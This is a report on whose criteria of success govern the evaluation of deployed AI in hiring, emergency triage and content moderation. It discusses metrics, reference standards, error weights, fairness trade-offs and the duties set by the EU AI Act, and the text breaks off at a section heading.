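# Whose definition of success governs how an AI deployment gets evaluated

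## Who is involved in a deployment and what each counts as success

A deployment evaluation assesses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in real use rather than before release. Employers use AI to sort job applications, hospitals use it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and online platforms use it to find posts that break their rules. Evaluating any of these systems requires a definition of success, but the organisation running the system, the staff working with it, the people whose applications, symptoms or posts go through it, and the authorities overseeing it may each want something different.

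Content moderation is a clear example of the disagreement. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set out to remove fewer posts by mistake. Among other steps, it raised the thresholds of its automated systems to require higher confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Over the same months, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook, meaning the share of content or of content views that breaks the rule, rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both rises to more sharing of such material, and the rise in violent content partly to its own effort to reduce mistakes.

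Three campaign groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, reached a harsher verdict after surveying 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, in 86 countries. Of these, 72% reported seeing more hate against protected groups and 92% felt less protected. The Advocate reported that the groups recruited respondents by email and social media, so the sample was not random and is weak evidence about the average user. Meta's figures are also inconclusive because they include only content that Meta's rules forbid. According to the groups, Meta had also weakened its rules on hate speech, so some of what respondents objected to may no longer have counted as a violation.

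YouTube made the opposite choice in 2020, when the pandemic sent its human reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let its software remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. Removals more than doubled in one quarter, to 11.4 million, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals also doubled, and YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, up from one in four. Whether either company's change succeeded depends on who is judging, and each company chose which of its numbers to publish.

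Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that most AI metrics reflect the priorities of model development, so managers don't know whether a tool saves their staff time or who is taking on new risks. (They belong to a forum that runs sponsored evaluations, so they have some stake in this claim.) *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) observes that AI experts or regulators have assessed fairness using criteria they chose themselves.

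### The five parties

The operator is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, recruitment firm, hospital or platform. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, if that is not the operator. End users work with the system directly. They include recruiters, triage nurses, patients typing into a symptom checker, and people posting or reading on a platform. Affected third parties neither run the system nor work with it, but its output affects them. They include job applicants, patients whom a nurse triages with its help, and targets of abusive posts. The regulator is the public authority that makes or enforces the rules.

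One person can hold several of these roles. A patient who uses a symptom checker at home is an end user, but becomes an affected third party when staff at a triage desk use an AI tool to assess them.

The literature names these roles inconsistently. In the EU's AI Act, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the vendor is roughly the "provider", the operator is roughly the "deployer", and "operator" covers both. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, calls employers the "end-users". Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, call job seekers "providers" because they provide the CVs. This report's usage is closest to *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which end users interact with a system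 and affected individuals do not necessarily do so. NIST adds that a vendor's tolerance for risk may differ from the operator's.

The AI Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. By that definition alone, a hiring tool could perform perfectly even if nobody had asked applicants what they wanted from it.

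### Hiring

The *AI in recruitment outcomes report* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sorts recruitment tools into sourcing, screening and selection. A screen starts with an application and a statement of what the job requires. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the stages of screens that use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The model reads the CV against the requirements and the employer's screening rules. It returns a shortlist recommendation, a score, a judgement on each qualification or a comparison between candidates, and a human may then review the result. If the model returns a score, a cutoff can decide who goes forward. In tests on 210 CVs, scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and comparisons changed with the order in which candidates were presented to the model.

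Recruiters use sourcing tools to find candidates before anyone has applied. At Jobindex, the Danish recruitment agency that Kaya and Bogers studied and where Kaya works, a model scores how well CVs from a database of more than 160,000 match a job posting, then shows recruiters the top of the list. Recruiters contact the people they like and encourage them to apply. The threshold for being considered is a place in the ranking, which depends on how far down the list a recruiter keeps reading. One recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV.

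The ICO (2024) noted that employers adopt such tools to save time and money, while jobseekers risk unfair exclusion and a loss of privacy. The table below compares plausible aims for all five parties. The vendor's is a guess based on its commercial interest.

| Party | In hiring | What it plausibly counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Employer or recruitment firm | Short time to hire, low cost, recruits who do the job well |
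| Vendor | Seller of the screening software | Customers who renew, scores that agree with recruiters |
| End user | Recruiter | A list worth reading, with no good candidate buried in it |
| Affected third party | Job applicant | A fair hearing on qualifications, a reason if rejected |
| Regulator | Equality or data protection authority | Equal selection rates across groups, fair and clearly explained use of personal data |

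### Emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency on arrival. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at three US emergency departments. It uses information staff already record: age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these it computes the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. The probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with an explanation, and the nurse may overrule it. The most urgent patients go straight to a clinician, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, and those at level 3 tend to wait longer.

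The tool can under-triage a patient, by rating their urgency too low, or over-triage them, by rating it too high. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* reports that under-triage may delay treatment of a serious illness, while over-triage uses up resources and worsens crowding, which harms other patients. So the affected third parties include everyone else in the waiting room. The nurse, who may well be tired, has three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

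| Party | In triage | What it plausibly counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Hospital | Shorter stays, more patients through the same beds, a sound margin |
| Vendor | Seller of the triage software | Nurses who follow the advice, a price the hospital can justify |
| End user | Triage nurse, or patient with a symptom checker | A quick decision that stands up later, or advice that is safe to follow |
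| Affected third party | Patient whom the nurse sorts, others waiting | No dangerous delay, a short wait |
| Regulator | Health or medical device authority | No avoidable harm, equal safety across patient groups |

### Content moderation

A moderation classifier scores a post for how likely it is to break a given rule. A platform can remove posts with very high scores at once, send doubtful ones to human reviewers and leave the rest up. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by its software in a normal quarter. By 2025 Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. For less severe violations, it had begun to rely more on user reports before acting. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes experiments with more advanced systems, with people still writing the policies and evaluating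 the AI. A user whose post is removed can usually appeal.

Large platforms often build their own classifiers, in which case operator and vendor are one.

| Party | In moderation | What it plausibly counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Platform | Few violations in view, few mistakes, low reviewing costs |
| Vendor | Outside supplier, if there is one | High accuracy on the platform's own labels |
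| End user | Person posting or reading | Permitted posts stay up, appeals work, the feed is bearable |
| Affected third party | Target of abusive posts | Abuse comes down before it spreads |
| Regulator | Online safety authority | Illegal content goes, lawful speech stays, users have redress |

### The terms of measurement

Suppose users publish 10,000 posts and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier removes 80 posts, 60 of them rightly. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of cases needing a flag that got one, which is 60/100, or 60%. If the platform lowers the threshold and the classifier removes 150 posts, 90 of them rightly, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 60%. The targets of abuse then face 10 missed posts instead of 40, but the number of permitted posts wrongly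 removed triples, from 20 to 60.

A platform can estimate precision by rechecking what it removed. Meta does this, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to find the violations among the posts left up, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out. Confirmed user reports give only an upper limit on recall. In the example, the classifier's true recall at its original threshold is 60%. If reviewers confirm 20 of its misses, they can conclude only that recall is at most 60/(60+20), or 75%, provided the 60 includes every correct removal.

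A party's success criterion is what it wants from a deployment, before anyone decides how to measure it. The target of abuse, for example, wants to be left alone. A metric is the number an evaluation reports, such as precision or recall, which nobody wants for its own sake. A metric is a proxy when it captures something easy to measure in place of what the party cares about. In the triage tool, hospital admission is a proxy for how ill a patient is, though it may also depend on how cautious the doctor is.

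Metrics for the same criterion can diverge. A user worried about wrongful removal might look at precision or at the number of wrongful removals, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that this number grows when Meta acts on more content, even if precision holds steady.

Every such score depends on a reference standard, the judgement or outcome that evaluators treat as correct. In the example, someone had to decide that 100 posts broke the rules. If that standard changes, the score changes too, even though the system is the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and suggests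 the 2% may reflect a stricter definition limited to harm.

What the system is compared with matters as much. One tool in that review over-triaged 29% of cases, the highest rate among the tools reviewed, but it looks better beside a rival symptom checker in the same study, which over-triaged 57.1%.

### Where aims overlap

The parties may agree more than the tables suggest. Kaya and Bogers interviewed ten recruiters, 16 other agency employees, nine job seekers and five companies about fairness in hiring. Almost everyone put qualifications first. A recruiter and several job seekers also agreed that fairness includes not wasting candidates' time, so tracking how many of the people an agency contacts go on to an interview would probably serve both groups. But it was job seekers who wanted a decent rejection with reasons. The study is small and covers one agency, but it offers direct evidence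 of what the parties say they want, which is scarce.

Definitions of success also overlap in triage. After the tool was introduced in the three departments Levin and colleagues studied, the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, which suits the hospital and presumably most patients. That reduction is worth US$12.6 million in operating margin if most costs are fixed, as hospital managers assume, but US$0.9 million if the cost per visit is constant, as policy analysts assume. (Levin works for Danaher, a diagnostics company.) Length of stay alone doesn't show whether a patient on the fast track should have seen a doctor at once.

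In content moderation, the interests of people who post and people targeted by hate speech conflict only when the system stays the same and its threshold for removing posts changes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) concludes that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Both groups therefore have reason to want human reviewers, even if cutting them would save the platform money.

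### When an evaluation encodes a criterion

A party that benefits from a metric someone else chose cannot stop them from dropping it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends consulting those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. Consultation only weakly protects these parties, so a stricter test seems right. An evaluation encodes a party's criterion if it measures that criterion or a reasonable proxy, if a bad result could change the verdict on the system, and if someone must then act. The questions for operators in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cover much the same points: who benefits and who suffers, what the baseline is, who monitors the system, and what would make the operator shut it down.

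New York City's law on hiring tools meets the measurement condition but not the other two, and it shows why measurement alone is not enough. The law requires audits to report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. But as *Auditing Work* explains, it sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly.

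This report groups the evidence by kind rather than by industry because who picked the measure differs from one kind to the next. It starts with theory on how the design of an evaluation can favour one party. It then covers regulators' rules and inspections, surveys of evaluators, New York's mandatory audits, platforms' published figures, field experiments and independent studies, and finally surveys of the people affected and their appeals and lawsuits.

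## How the design of an evaluation favours one party's criterion

Someone has to make at least seven choices to turn a goal such as safe triage or a fair hearing for applicants into a number. The table gives an example of each choice and lists the party that stands to gain from each option.

| Choice | One option, and who gains | Another option, and who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Hiring: whether a recruiter would shortlist the applicant (the vendor, because records of past shortlists are plentiful) | Whether the person does the job well (the employer, and good applicants whom recruiters used to overlook) |
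| Reference standard | Moderation: the majority view of paid labellers (the platform, and users who think as the labellers do) | The view of the people a post targets (those people) |
| Denominator | Moderation: wrongful removals as a share of all permitted posts (the platform) | Wrongful removals as a share of removals (people whose posts disappeared) |
| Comparator | Triage: the same department last year (the hospital and the vendor) | What the money would have bought in extra nurses (nurses, perhaps patients) |
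| Weights on errors | Triage: a miss counts the same as a false alarm (a hospital short of beds) | A miss counts as much as many false alarms (critically ill patients) |
| Time horizon | Hiring: days taken to fill the vacancy (the recruitment firm) | How the recruit is doing after a year (the employer and the recruit) |
| Subgroups reported | Hiring: sex and race only (an employer with less to answer for) | Disability and age as well (disabled and older applicants) |

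### The outcome predicted

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how an employer's wish for "good" sales staff becomes something measurable that a machine-learning system can be built to predict. The employer might want personable people, but sales figures are easier to measure than personability, so "good" comes to mean "likely to sell a lot". An evaluation then scores the system on how well it predicts sales. This criterion suits an employer interested in revenue, but it disadvantages applicants from any group to whom the firm has always given the worst territories, because the sales records make them look like poor sellers.

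An evaluation can easily miss that a system undervalues some people because, as Passi and Barocas point out, the data for testing a system usually come from the same process as the data for training it. If both sets of data undervalue the same people, a system that undervalues them too is scored as correct.

One of the two also spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist inside a US e-commerce company and saw a project's goal change. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads, and decided that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Predicting that required data on dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The company did have rough credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and people in the market believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan.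 So a good lead came to mean a person with a score above 500. The company halted the project after its models did little better than chance near that threshold. If the models had worked, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even one willing to lend to them.

Nobody set out to exclude these borrowers. The team based its choices mostly on the data it had and the price of buying more, and never explicitly debated their ethics. It isn't obvious which version was fairer, since matching leads to dealers would have copied the dealers' existing biases. But both versions measured a lead's quality to the dealer, who was the paying customer, and nobody proposed to predict whether the borrower would end up with a loan worth having.

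*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a way to check such substitutions from the social sciences. A "construct" is something an evaluator cares about but cannot observe, such as how urgently a patient needs care. Evaluators have to infer it from what they can observe, and the inference can go wrong in two ways. A measure lacks reliability if it gives different results when nothing has changed. For example, one New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A measure lacks validity if it captures the wrong thing.

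Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. If an evaluator uses hospital admission to measure urgency, the measure has face validity, meaning that it looks plausible, because hospitals admit sicker patients more often. Its content validity, which requires the measure to capture the whole construct and nothing else, is less certain, since admission may also depend on free beds. The evaluator could test convergent validity by comparing admissions with an established urgency rating, and discriminant validity by checking whether admissions vary with something that should not matter, such as insurance. Predictive validity concerns whether admission predicts related outcomes that the measure leaves out, such as death within a month. Hypothesis validity concerns whether the measure supports what doctors already believe, for instance that chest pain is more dangerous at 70 than at 20.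 Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure.

A hospital could check most of these using its own records. The consequences are harder to judge without hearing from patients, so they probably matter most to affected third parties. They are also easy to skip. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Wallach and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind both warned that evaluators tend to measure what is easy instead of what is important.

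### The reference standard

In content moderation, companies often pay several people to label each comment and treat the majority's label as the truth. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much disagreement this hides, using 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had paid people to label as toxic or not. Between four and ten people had labelled each comment.

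Some disagreement is only carelessness, so the researchers first estimated how often people give a label other than their usual one. They used about 100,000 cases in which someone labelled the same comment again, and the estimate was roughly 12% of the time. They then scored classifiers against each labeller's usual answer instead of the majority's.

A classifier that always matches the majority would get a perfect score under ordinary scoring. Under the new scoring, its precision was 0.77 and its recall only 0.49, meaning that when a labeller found a comment toxic, the classifier agreed less than half the time. A real classifier's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The adjustment made much less difference on tasks where people mostly agree. A majority-matching classifier kept 99.7% accuracy at telling apart the meanings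 of a word, and 91% at recognising objects in pictures.

A year later, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing the voters openly. In its data, labellers disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Its system learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. The operator specifies who fills the twelve jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their ratings and takes the median jury's verdict.

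Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the 16 usable answers. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found among the original labellers, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the labellers more than usual. Sixteen moderators are too few to show what moderators in general would choose, but the result shows that the choice of jurors changes many verdicts. The method doesn't settle who should choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could leave out a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy.

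The classifiers in both studies are long out of date, but a better model would not remove the disagreement, because it is between people. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) looked more closely at who loses from this disagreement, using removal judgements from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments. Respondents who were women, Asian, Black, Hispanic, lesbian, gay or bisexual wanted somewhat more removed than their counterparts did. Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of different make-up and calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived would disappear.

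As the share of men in a team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that mirrored the US population served women slightly better than men (17.5% against 14.9%), while one resembling Reddit's mostly male moderators served them worse (12.1% against 15.0%). Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group under all four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%, so proportional representation did not protect them equally. Members of the same group may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed and finds that automated moderation misses the range of views among their members.

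Platform reviewers may disagree even when they apply written rules instead of personal taste. Chen and Lee's respondents gave their own opinions, and the simulation does not estimate what happens on any real platform. But for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under guidelines they had refined together, and they still disagreed on 163 of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and on 120 borderline posts. Most of the disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. A third person settled each dispute, so the finished benchmark has one right answer per post, as older ones did.

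Raw disagreement rates probably exaggerate the conflict. In *ToxiREX* (2026), labellers gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and marked cases where different answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

Some researchers now account for the disagreement that remains among labellers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores models separately on items that labellers agree about and items they dispute. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests ways to predict which posts people will disagree about, so that a platform can send those to human review. Both can help an operator see where its system's answers are open to dispute, but the operator still has to decide whose answer to use for the disputed posts.

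### The denominator and the comparator

The moderation classifier from the previous section removed 80 of 10,000 posts, 20 of them wrongly. The platform can correctly report those mistakes as 25% of its removals or as 0.2% of the 9,900 permitted posts. The first figure is closer to what people want to know when their own post is removed, while the second makes the platform look better. Similarly, the 40 rule-breaking posts the classifier missed are 40% of all violations but only 0.4% of the posts left up. A platform that counts only successful appeals as errors also shrinks the numerator, because it leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

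The comparator is just as open to choice. When a hospital compares waiting times with last year's, it credits the tool with the effects of everything else that changed. A vendor of hiring software would presumably like to compare it with tired recruiters skimming CVs, whereas a rejected applicant has in mind a recruiter who reads each CV in full. Critics can also skew the evaluation by comparing the tool with a perfect one, which no tool can match. A reasonable comparator is whatever would happen without the tool, though the parties may not agree on what that is. For example, one party might compare the tool with hiring more nurses, which the hospital may never have intended to do.

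### The weights on the two kinds of error

Suppose 1,000 people arrive at an emergency department and 50 are critically ill. The hospital can set its triage tool to either of two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Critically ill and flagged | 35 | 48 |
| Critically ill but missed | 15 | 2 |
| False alarms | 65 | 252 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 885 | 698 |

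Threshold B misses 13 fewer critically ill patients, at the price of 187 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Write C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). The total costs are then:

- Threshold A: 15 × C_FN + 65 × C_FP
- Threshold B: 2 × C_FN + 252 × C_FP

B is better when 13 × C_FN is greater than 187 × C_FP, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 187/13, or about 14.4, times as bad as a false alarm. A is better for everyone else. A patient with chest pain would probably choose B. A manager with no free beds might choose A, and so might a patient with a broken wrist who has already waited four hours.

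The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let p be the probability that the patient is critically ill. Leaving the patient unflagged costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the cheaper option when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 14.4 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/15.4, or 6.5%. This matches the table, where moving from A to B flags 200 more patients, 13 of whom (6.5%) are critically ill.

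The rule assumes that the tool's probabilities are right and that each extra false alarm does as much harm as the last. The second assumption is doubtful in a crowded department, where the 250th false alarm may delay someone who is seriously ill. People also disagree widely about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For tools that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. If estimates for triage varied as much, the cutoff could be anywhere from about 6% to 28%, and both A and B would have defenders.

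Even when an evaluator doesn't state how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, the choice of metric implies a number. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, treats the two errors as equally bad. A does much better on accuracy, with 92.0% against 74.6% for B. But a tool that flagged nobody would score 95%, which is a reason to be wary of relying on accuracy here. Another common metric, balanced accuracy, averages the share of critically ill patients flagged with the share of other patients left unflagged. B does better on this metric, with 84.7% against 81.6% for A. Because there are 19 times as many patients who are not critically ill, balanced accuracy treats one miss as equal to 19 false alarms. Choosing either metric, even out of habit, therefore favours either the manager's criterion or that of the patient with chest pain.

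### The time horizon and the subgroups

A short evaluation period favours parties whose benefits arrive early. A recruitment firm knows within weeks how quickly it filled a post, but an employer may need a year to find out whether the recruit was any good. In triage, a hospital can measure length of stay as soon as the patient leaves, but it may discover a missed illness only when the patient returns.

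At the National Academies workshop, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued for randomised trials lasting years, partly because a prediction can change the behaviour of the person it concerns. But other speakers complained about the cost of thorough evaluation, and a vendor may replace its system before a long trial ends. A sensible compromise would be to report the early results and commit to a date for the later ones.

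An evaluation that reports only an average favours people who are close to that average. In the jury study, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual labellers' ratings by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That figure hides a gap between groups, since the error was 0.83 for Asian labellers and 1.12 for Black labellers. Modelling each labeller separately cut these errors to 0.62 and 0.65. But evaluators can only report results for groups they have data on. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the workshop that advocates had asked why New York City's audits of hiring tools left out disability, and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

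### Why one metric cannot satisfy everyone

Even if an evaluation reports results for every subgroup, someone must still decide which rate should be equal across groups. The people who use a system and the people it assesses tend to care about different rates. At threshold A, a nurse who sees a flag wants to know how often flags are right, and 35 of 100 are. A critically ill patient wants to know how often the tool misses people in that condition, and it misses 15 of 50. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) distinguishes rates calculated among people who received the same decision, like the nurse's, from rates calculated among people with the same true condition, like the patient's.

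The same split occurs in hiring. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), a firm may care most about the probability that a person it hires is qualified. A qualified applicant presumably cares more about the probability of being selected. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) expresses this as utility. If selection is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection 0, the average utility of qualified applicants equals the system's recall.

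A dispute over COMPAS, a US criminal justice tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, made this conflict public. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The data also supported the reply from Northpointe, the vendor, that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with such scores went on to reoffend.

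Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are positive cases receive the same average score in each group.
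- Balance for the negative class: people who are not positive cases also receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive cases. All three can nearly hold only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The result also applies to human judgement, so returning to human decisions does not avoid the problem.

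Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, and hers is easier to follow. Let p now stand for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, FNR for the share of positive cases missed and FPR for the share of negative cases wrongly flagged. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

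Content moderation works the same way. Imagine two forums with 1,000 posts each, of which 100 break the rules on the first and 50 on the second. The classifier has 75% precision and 60% recall on both. On the first forum it removes 80 posts, 20 of them wrongly, which is 2.2% of the 900 permitted posts. On the second it removes 40 posts, 10 of them wrongly, which is 1.1% of the 950 permitted posts. The platform can truthfully say that its removals are equally reliable on both forums. Yet people who follow the rules are about twice as likely to lose a post on the first, because other users there break the rules more often. Reducing the wrongful removals on that forum would mean giving up equal precision or equal recall.

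Researchers have looked for ways around the theorems. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article by one of the theorem's co-authors, surveys these attempts and notes that the conflict also applies to employment. One idea is to let the system decide only a subset of cases in which the groups' base rates match, and leave the rest to people. All three conditions can then hold for the system's cases, but the people who decide the rest face the same conflict.

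The base rates may also be wrong, since they depend on the reference standard. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, but police miss some people who commit crimes and arrest some who don't. Similarly, if labellers mistake a community's slang for abuse, its forum will appear to have more violations than it does. In such cases, better labels might reduce the conflict between the conditions. Where base rates really do differ, someone has to choose between them. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about values, and object that stating it mathematically excludes the people it affects most.

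### Evaluations that answer to several parties

Evaluators of public programmes faced this problem long before AI. In the late 1970s the US National Institute of Education tried giving people with a stake in two education programmes a say in the programmes' evaluation. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who reviewed the approach in 1983, thought it held modest promise because it could make evaluations fairer and widen the range of information they collected. But people often couldn't say in advance what they would need to know, and consulting them did not remove the conflicts between them.

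In *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln divided stakeholders into those who run a programme, those who benefit from it and those who suffer from it. In their method, the evaluator collects each group's claims and concerns and puts them to the other groups. The groups agree on some points. The evaluator gathers evidence on the rest and takes it to a negotiation.

A serious objection to evaluating a deployment by every party's criterion is that the results won't settle any decision. If a hospital reports precision for its nurses, missed cases for its patients and length of stay for its managers, each party can quote its own number and the hospital can do what it already planned to do. The objection is especially serious when one party holds most of the power.

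But a single metric also weighs the parties against each other, as the choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy showed, without making the weights explicit. The parties also do not need to agree on everything. In the triage example, someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad both prefer threshold B. They disagree about the threshold only with people whose figure is below 14.4.

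A hospital can also evaluate a tool by several parties' criteria and still reach a verdict if it sets limits beforehand. Suppose it promises patients no more than 5 misses per 1,000 arrivals and promises nurses no more than 150 false alarms. Threshold A produces too many misses, and threshold B produces too many false alarms. If no threshold between them meets both limits, the hospital needs a better tool or more staff.

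Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told a National Academies workshop that frontline workers and community members rarely get real influence over what to measure, even when AI projects involve them. He recommended bringing in people who know the work to help define success before anyone builds the tool.

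## What regulators' rules and inspections ask for

Lawmakers and regulators could settle some of these choices by naming an outcome, setting a metric or making operators consult the people affected. The main rules for hiring and triage software in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rarely do any of these. Most require a company to have some process for checking or describing its system, and let the company decide what a good result is.

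### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify. The list covers systems meant for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that ranks CVs for recruiters, like the one at Jobindex, would almost certainly count. The list also covers systems that classify emergency calls, prioritize the dispatch of ambulances and other responders, or triage emergency patients. A symptom checker used at home is a less certain case, though it may fall under the Act's separate provisions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Content moderation is not on the list, but platforms have reporting duties under the Digital Services Act instead.

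A vendor can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring job applicants on their suitability very probably counts as profiling.

### What vendors and operators must check

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from operators. The vendor has to establish whether the system still meets the Act's own requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

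Accuracy is probably the requirement closest to what patients and applicants want. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must state in the instructions for use which accuracy metrics it chose and how the system scored on them. A triage vendor could therefore choose as its metric the share of all patients classified correctly, which favoured the riskier threshold in the earlier example. The vendor has to include results for particular groups of people only when "appropriate".

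Under Article 26, the operator must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it according to the instructions. The vendor thus influences both its own monitoring and the operator's. If the operator has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. New York City's law on hiring tools has no comparable duty to act. But this duty depends on the operator noticing the problem. An employer that tracks only how often its recruiters accept the tool's suggestions is unlikely to discover that the tool rejects good applicants, because it never sees those applicants at work.

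The Act requires vendors to report serious incidents, which it defines by outcomes such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An unlawful rejection could qualify, but a rejected applicant rarely knows why the software ranked someone else higher.

Article 27 addresses fundamental rights more directly by requiring certain operators to assess a system's likely effects on those rights before they first use it. These operators are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess its triage tool, and a city council would have to assess its CV screener, but an ordinary private employer could use the same screener without this assessment.

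The operator must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This duty comes closer than any other in the Act to the criteria of affected third parties. But the operator writes the assessment itself, before it has any results, and does not have to use any particular metric. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but the article itself does not require this.

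### Which EU duties apply now

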